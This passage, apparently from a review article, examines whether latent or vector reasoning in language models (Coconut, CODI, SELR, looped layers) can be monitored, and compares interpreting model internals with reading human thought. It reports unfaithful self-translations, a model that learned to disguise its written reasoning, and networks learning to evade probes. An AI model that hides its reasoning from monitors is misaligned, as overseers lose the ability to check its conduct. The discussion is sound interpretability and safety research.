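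Coconut's apparent search therefore takes place in steps it doesn't need. Its latent steps matter a great deal in arithmetic, but the version with an altered training order did better when the researchers removed them.

Removal tests can mislead, so Aswal and colleagues also ran the models on one problem and inserted activations from another. On the route problems, inserting the latent steps did nothing to restore the other problem's output. In arithmetic, inserting all the latent steps together had the strongest effect of any change for Coconut and CODI. Their influence varied in degree, and much of it came from a few directions in the vectors.

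Aswal and colleagues recommend treating latent steps as "hidden computation, not hidden explanation". Most of their evidence comes from GPT-2, and Chang and colleagues studied models with up to 8 billion parameters, so larger models may use their vectors differently. But Chang's own removal and replacement tests fit Aswal's conclusion better than the claim that the vectors faithfully encode the reasoning.

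### Models that translate themselves

One way to try to avoid the problem is to train a model to explain its own vectors, as Zhao and colleagues did with a method called SELR (self-explainable latent reasoning). SELR trains one model to reach the right answer through latent steps and, at the same time, to translate those steps back into the written reasoning from its training examples. The model doesn't see the original question while translating, so the details have to come from the vectors.

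The method scored 42.5% on GSM8k, while a Coconut model that Zhao and colleagues trained for comparison scored 30.8%. But it raised the average accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images by less than one percentage point over the unmodified model. That model's translations matched the reference reasoning more closely than those of Heima, an earlier method that uses separate, larger models as translators.

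A close match to the reference shows that the vectors contain the reference's steps, but the model may have reached its answer another way. To measure faithfulness, Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate from 0 to 1 how well each translation agreed with the model's final answer. For the best version, the average rating was 0.53 when the answer was right and 0.24 when it was wrong. They take this gap as a sign that the translations reflect real reasoning.

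A simpler explanation is that the model learned to translate from examples of correct reasoning, so it may tend to write correct reasoning whatever the network did. Such text would match the model's answer more often when the answer was right, which would produce the same gap. One of Zhao and colleagues' examples seems to fit this explanation. A ship sails for three hours at 10 miles per hour and returns at 6. The translation correctly calculated that the ship sailed 30 miles out and took 30 / 6 = 5 hours to return, but the model's answer was 2. An overseer who saw only the translation would not have known that anything had gone wrong.

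Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the example is unfaithful and say that "self-explainable" doesn't guarantee transparency. They also argue that the usual tests of written reasoning have no direct counterpart for vectors. But the hint test by Ferreira and colleagues works on latent models, and one could apply it to SELR by checking whether the translation includes a hint that changed the answer. A researcher could also edit the vectors for the problem about John until the translation reads 5 × 400 instead of 3 × 400. If the model uses the translated step, its answer should change from 60 to 100. SELR's translations are legible, but until someone runs such tests, nobody will know how often they are faithful.

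In its measure of hidden reasoning, Redwood Research counts Coconut's steps as opaque because it accepts only tokens that keep the meanings they had when the model learned from ordinary text. It also does not accept a latent reasoner modified to convert its steps into words and back, since the words would then be a way to store vectors.

### What is known about leading models

The public evidence about leading models mostly concerns GPT-6 Astra. The claim that it loops its layers comes from a 1 September 2026 report in the news outlet *The Information*, which cited one anonymous source. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes the reaction to the report. "Neuralese" is a popular name for reasoning in a form people can't reliably understand, such as vectors. Ryan Greenblatt, whose tests showed that recent models benefit from filler, said the news,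 if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He didn't deny that Astra uses loops. If he is right, Astra isn't like Coconut, because it still has to write tokens after a limited amount of computation. Astral Codex Ten explains his argument by comparing loops to extra layers. If loops take a network from 120 layers to 180, the chain of steps it can hide is no longer than in an ordinary 180-layer network, and developers have been adding layers for years without much protest.

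The argument is reasonable, but outsiders can't check it. OpenAI has never said how many layers GPT-4 has, so they can't convert "within a factor of two" into a number. Depth is also a poor guide to how much a model can do in one pass. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models on 43 sets of tasks without written reasoning. It found that GPT-5.5 and similar models succeed half the time on questions that take people about three minutes, and that this figure has roughly doubled every year since 2019. AISI's 30.9 minutes for Astra isn't directly comparable, since AISI used only mathematics, but an increase from 3 minutes to 31 would normally take more than three years at that rate. A modest increase in depth can evidently come with a large increase in what a model can do without writing.

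### Will developers give up words?

Speed is the strongest commercial reason to move reasoning from words to vectors. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on maths problems with pictures, the latent model took 0.81 seconds per question, while a version trained to write its reasoning took 7.05. *The Latent Space*, a survey of the field by Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), adds that many words in a written argument serve only grammar and coherence, and that vectors suit images better. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* collects six arguments that companies will switch and seven that they won't. Two of the six arguments for a switch are that text loses a lot of information and that developers rely less than they used to on the first stage of training, in which models learn from human text.

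So far, latent reasoning has matched or beaten written reasoning mostly on tasks where reasoning in words doesn't help much. It trailed written reasoning by about five percentage points in the arithmetic tests by Ferreira and colleagues, and by more than 20 in Zhao's. A company that sells a model for difficult work would give up accuracy as well as oversight by switching to latent reasoning.

Training methods such as Coconut, CODI, SIM-CoT and SELR also still depend on written reasoning steps, and Chen and colleagues found that training without such steps failed. Models pick up much of their reasoning from human text, so they would have to learn to reason in vectors almost from scratch. Training on vectors is also slower, because each latent vector depends on the one before it, whereas a network can process every position at once when the correct text is known in advance. None of these obstacles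 is permanent, and a method that trained latent reasoning from final answers alone would remove the most important one.

Loops are easier to adopt because they leave the written reasoning in place. They also have drawbacks, which could explain why a company would loop its layers a few times but not a thousand times. Astral Codex Ten points out that running more layers for each token leaves computing power for fewer tokens, so a company has to balance the two. Looping a layer also reuses the knowledge it already has, without adding room for more as a new layer would. These drawbacks don't guarantee that the number of loops will stay at a safe level, and the best balance for performance could shift towards more loops.

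Some safety researchers therefore want companies to refuse even small steps in this direction, to preserve a norm that nobody trades monitorability for performance.

If companies adopt latent reasoning, they could design it to be easier to monitor. Ferreira and colleagues suggest mixing latent steps with written ones, or reserving some of the vectors and training them to show properties that an overseer wants to check. Nobody has yet tested whether this would still work after the training that leading models go through. Baker's cheating model learned to disguise its written reasoning, and earlier experiments showed that networks can also learn to hide information from probes. A person can at least read written reasoning and notice that it has become vague or strange. If the reasoning is in vectors, the first sign of trouble might be that a probe no longer finds anything, which is also what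 an overseer would see if nothing were wrong.

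## How do a person's verbal thought and a model's internals differ as things to interpret?

People can't see into a colleague's mind, so they judge the colleague's reasoning from what the colleague says and does. They may expect to judge a model's reasoning the same way. How far the comparison holds depends on what an observer can record, whether the observer can rerun a thought and alter it, how much the observer has in common with the thinker, what role words play in the thinking, and what pressures shape how the thinker reports it.

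### What an observer can record

Anyone who has a model's weights can record every number it computes with no measurement error, while recordings of a brain are far less complete and precise. For a ten-token prompt, the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B contains about 600,000 numbers.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood flow, which takes several seconds to rise and fall, long enough for a speaker to say many words. Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, used a language model to propose likely word sequences and kept the ones that best fitted the scan. To train the decoder, they scanned three people for 16 hours each as they listened to stories. The decoder could then produce text from scans taken while these people heard stories, imagined stories or watched silent films.

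The decoder's word error rate was 92% to 94%, counting wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the original. Matuschak, in his notes on the study, calls this score misleading because the decoder mostly captures the gist. For example, one narrator described not knowing whether to scream, cry or run away, and then saying "leave me alone". In the decoded version, the narrator started to scream and cry, and someone else said the line about being left alone. Like the J-lens, the decoder preserved the mood and the subject but lost who said what to whom.

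Electrodes inside the brain are more precise. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) studied four people whose speech was severely impaired by paralysis. Each had a few hundred electrodes in or near the part of the brain that controls speaking. Three of them imagined saying sentences the researchers gave them, while a decoder turned the signals into text. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the error rate was between 14% and 33%. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, tested with two people, it was between 26% and 54%.

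These conditions were unusually favourable for reading verbal thought, because participants were deliberately saying known sentences in their heads. The researchers also asked people to think freely, for instance about a favourite film quotation. The decoder produced more words than when people tried to clear their minds, but most of its sentences were gibberish. Kunz and colleagues did not publish these sentences because they couldn't tell whether the output represented what the person had thought. Researchers using natural language autoencoders also can't tell whether the text represents the model's internals.

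The decoder did better when the researchers could predict what a person would be thinking. They showed two participants a grid of coloured shapes and asked them to count one kind, without telling them to count in words. The decoded numbers tended to rise during each trial, as they would if the participants were counting silently.

Newer work without implants has included many more people. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025) draws on recordings of electrical and magnetic brain activity from 723 people. They were all reading or listening, so the study shows what a decoder can recover about words people read or hear, not about their private thoughts.

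### Running the same thought again

A researcher can save a model's state halfway through a sentence, continue from there a thousand times, and change a single vector in half of the runs. Nobody can do this with a person, who will remember the first attempt when asked to try again. The brain's signals also drift. Kunz and colleagues first recorded attempted speech and inner speech in separate blocks of trials, but they couldn't tell a real difference in average activity from drift between blocks, so they had to repeat the experiment with the two kinds of speech mixed together.

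The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, their 2026 commentary on the J-space experiments, that exchanging one reportable thought for another, as Gurnee and colleagues did with the spider and the ant, "remains a dream for neuroscientists". The choice-blindness experiments came fairly close, but Johansson and colleagues could switch only the photograph, not the person's memory of choosing it.

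In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) changed both the text and the activations of Claude Opus 4.1. He made "bread" the model's reply where the word made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model answered that it was an accident. When he repeated the test and added a vector for bread to the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, not just on the text, and Lindsey could falsify the evidence it relied on by changing those activations.

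Edits of this kind can also put a network into a state it would never reach by itself. When Lindsey added vectors too strongly, the model's answers strayed from the question or became garbled. One version, given a strong vector for vegetables, wrote "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Such tests also require access to a model's activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, wanted to check Lindsey's results but had to use other models, because Anthropic does not release Claude's weights.

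### What the observer has in common with the thinker

A listener who hears "I'm hungry" knows a lot about what the speaker will do next, partly from having been hungry. *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models* gives evidence that people's brains also represent meanings in similar ways. It reports that researchers have trained decoders on some people's brain responses to stories and transferred them to other people by matching the two groups' responses to silent films.

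A model has learned from human writing, so its explanations sound familiar, which can mislead a reader. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, but Lindsey and colleagues found that it had used a different method. Many readers learned to carry at school, so they would have had no reason to doubt the explanation.

The model may have learned how to add and how to explain addition separately. It could learn to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, but to add correctly it needed only some method that produced the right next token. Training does not require the explanation to match the method the model uses.

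A person might do better on part of the same question. Someone who adds 36 and 60 and then takes away 1 can usually say so, as Ericsson and Simon would expect. But most adults remember that 6 plus 9 is 15, and they can't describe how their memory found it. The model did its calculation in one forward pass, without any written steps, so it may have been asked about something it had no way to report. Dehaene and Naccache compare the mismatch to optical illusions, which can change what people report seeing without changing how their hands move.

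*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes a test that could catch such cases without anyone reading the explanation. It checks whether a model's decision and its later report about the decision rely on the same internal computation. If they don't, the report is unlikely to describe how the model decided, however plausible it sounds.

### What the words do

One of Kunz's participants memorised a sequence of three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions. In one version of the task, the researchers told her to remember the arrows either in words, such as "up, right, up", or as a picture. She remembered them perfectly both ways, but the signals from her speech area reflected the sequence more strongly when she used words. An observer who could read only her inner speech might have missed the plan when she used a picture, and her performance would not have revealed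 the omission.

A written token has a more definite role in a language model than verbal thought has in a person, because it carries a result back to the first layer. The word-like directions in the J-space can also affect behaviour before the model writes anything. After discussions with Dehaene and Naccache, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage that mentioned croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, but not France. They asked it to name either the country or a different one. When they removed the direction for "France" from the earlier layers of the J-space, Claude could still name France when asked to, but it wrongly named France about five times as often when asked for a different country. It needed the word-like representation to avoid the obvious answer. Removing the direction from later layers just made "France" less likely under both instructions.

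Dehaene and Naccache interpret such results through the global neuronal workspace, a theory of conscious access that they helped to develop. Access here means that a person can report a piece of information, reason with it and use it to control what they do. According to the theory, most of the brain's specialised processes run without awareness, and a person gains access to a piece of information when a widespread network of neurons broadcasts it to those processes. They find many similarities in the J-space. Many parts of the model read from it and write to it, several kinds of reasoning use the same content, and routine tasks can go on without it. But they also list differences:

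| | Human workspace | Claude's J-space |
|---|---|---|
| How information enters | Suddenly and all at once, about a quarter of a second after a stimulus | Early layers can keep two readings of something ambiguous, and later ones quickly settle on one |
| How much it holds | Usually three or four items | About 25 word directions, but probably around six separate ideas |
| What carries it | Probably neurons with long connections | Directions spread over the same units as everything else |
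| What sustains it | Loops between brain regions | Successive layers, and tokens that return as input |
| Access to the past | Memories that outlast a conversation | All earlier tokens in the conversation, but no lasting memory of it |

The first row is less settled than the rest. Dehaene and Naccache originally wrote that nobody had shown sudden entry in the J-space, and the evidence about ambiguity came from an analysis Anthropic added later. The model also did somewhat worse at arithmetic when it had to keep a concept active, which suggests a limited capacity, though perhaps not the same limit as in people.

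One similarity is that the model can report what is in the J-space. This partly follows from how the J-lens works, so the findings about reasoning and routine tasks are better evidence. Dehaene and Naccache were comparing the model with their own theory, in close contact with the Anthropic team, and scientists who favour a different theory might have chosen other comparisons.

A model is easier to observe because it has no internal loops. An ordinary transformer computes nothing between forward passes, so a record of all the passes includes everything it did. A person keeps thinking between sentences, with or without words.

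### Asking a model what is in its activations

People often find out what someone is thinking by asking them. Philosophers say that a person has privileged access to a thought or feeling if they know about it in a way that others can't. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses the example of hunger, which others have to infer from someone's face, words or body. For a model's self-report to be useful in the same way, it has to contain more than an outsider could work out from the text.

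Some apparent successes fail this test. A model can estimate its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses tokens, but another model can estimate it equally well from the same text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar failure with grammar. When researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical, each model's answers matched its own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

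Lindsey avoided the problem by changing the activations directly, so that the prompt contained no clue. He found a vector for each concept by the same kind of subtraction Gurnee and colleagues used. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its activations and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, he added a vector to the residual stream at one layer, at an adjustable strength.

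The model succeeded only if it gave a coherent answer, said it detected a thought, did so before mentioning the word, and named the right concept. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. Without an injection, none of Anthropic's released models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. The vectors also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so it wasn't just becoming more agreeable.

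Most attempts failed. Sometimes the model denied detecting anything even though the injected concept affected its answer. With a vector for "ocean", it wrote that it detected no thought and added that the ocean was calm. The model also did much worse without an explanation of the experiment. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested it had recognised the concept. Even when the model named the right word, it often added details the experiment couldn't check, such as that the thought felt intense.

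### Noticing something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, soon repeated the experiment on open models, injecting 821 concepts into a large Qwen model and a large Llama model. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4% to 54% of its coherent answers, but it named the right concept in at most 14%. Llama's highest rates were 32% for reporting an injection and 13% for naming the right concept. Neither model reported an injection in the 30 or 50 trials without one.

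"Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses at the injected concept. Both models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the concept was. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who gave plausible reasons for a choice without knowing what had caused it.

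Some of the detections may not be genuine either. At many layers, injecting a concept made Qwen as likely to output a claim that another model had received an injection as a claim that it had received one itself. Even at one of the layers where this problem was small, a strong injection led Qwen in 29% of cases to output a claim that it felt as though it had hands. Reports of injected thoughts were more common than that, so Lederman and Mahowald still think some detection is real.

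To test what the models were detecting, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but left its activations alone. Llama-3.1-70B had seemed good at detecting injections, but it often reported one on these trials too. When it had to choose between an altered prompt, altered activations and neither, it did little better than chance. Its earlier success could have come from detecting only that something was odd.

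They also argue that a correct report need not involve a representation of the model's own state. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever a vector became unusually long. The report would often be correct, but producing it wouldn't involve examining a thought in any interesting sense. Lindsey accepts that he did not directly demonstrate such a representation. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) found that models' reports tracked changes to their hidden states even when the visible text stayed the same. The paper presents this finding, along with its analysis of how models regulate the answer, as support for self-monitoring in a functional sense.

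The low rate of correct naming matters more than this dispute to someone trying to read a model. Even when a model can't name the signal it detects, its report could still alert an overseer to examine the activations. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) offers some evidence that such detection could work outside injection tests. In models trained to report internal signals, the components that detect injections also helped to report signals that arose without an injection.

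### What pushes the report one way or another

Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that a model's training can change its answer as much as injecting a thought does. Before its later training, Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not one had been injected. OLMo, a model with every training stage available, began to actually detect injected thoughts only after developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, a kind of training with no special connection to introspection.

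The researchers also traced how Gemma answers. Some of its features push it to say "no" by default. An injected vector activates other features, which suppress the first group and allow a "yes". Macar and colleagues suspected that developers had also taught the model to deny having thoughts when they trained it to refuse certain requests. They removed the direction in its activations that controls refusal:

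| | Unmodified Gemma | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Detected an injection | 10.8% | 63.8% |
| Detected it and named the concept | 4.6% | 24.1% |
| False alarms | 0% | 7.3% |

Detections rose more than false alarms, which suggests the change did more than make Gemma more likely to answer "yes". Gemma had apparently been detecting many injections even when it answered "no".

A prompt can have a similar effect. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model normally denied that anything had been injected, although the logit lens showed signs of detection that faded in the last layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model's sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6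 percentage points.

In other cases, no prompt has worked. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers injected a model with a state they associate with pain. The state changed the model's behaviour, and the researchers could decode it at the point where the model forms its answer. They could also train the model to name the state without error. But when they simply asked, the model reported it no more often than in matched controls, apart from one difference of 2.2 percentage points. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that such a state is absent.

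Expectations and motives can affect people's reports too. Hurlburt's participants often reported inner speech because they expected to find it, much as the document made Qwen more likely to report an injection. People may also want to seem consistent or to hide something. But a listener usually knows what a speaker stands to gain, while outsiders often don't know what a model's developers rewarded. On the other hand, researchers can remove a model's reluctance to answer and ask again, which nobody can do with a person.

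A person can also keep a thought private. Kunz and colleagues built a decoder that ignored inner speech until the participant silently said a password, which it recognised in nearly 99% of tests. Language models have no such control over whether a researcher reads their activations, though a model trained against a probe might learn to evade that probe.

### Which is easier to interpret?

| | Person | Model | Which is easier |
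|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | A small and noisy sample of brain activity | Every activation | Model |
| Rerunning and altering | Researchers can mostly change only what the person sees or hears | Researchers can change any step and repeat it | Model |
| Common ground | A similar brain, body and life | Knowledge of human writing | Person |
| Role of words | People can often use pictures or wordless thought instead | Written steps carry results forward when a task is too long for one pass | Model, on long enough tasks |
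| Pressures on the report | Self-image, expectations and motives that a listener may recognise | Training that outsiders may know little about | Person, unless the observer can study the training |

The largest advantages of interpreting a model rather than a person go to those who have the model's weights and the tools to interpret its activations. A developer can test whether a model's explanation matches its computation, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the sum, and no psychologist can do this as directly with a person. A customer who sees only an answer and a summary of the reasoning can't run that test. That customer can probably interpret a colleague more easily, by drawing on what people have in common and perhaps knowing why the colleague would want to mislead them.
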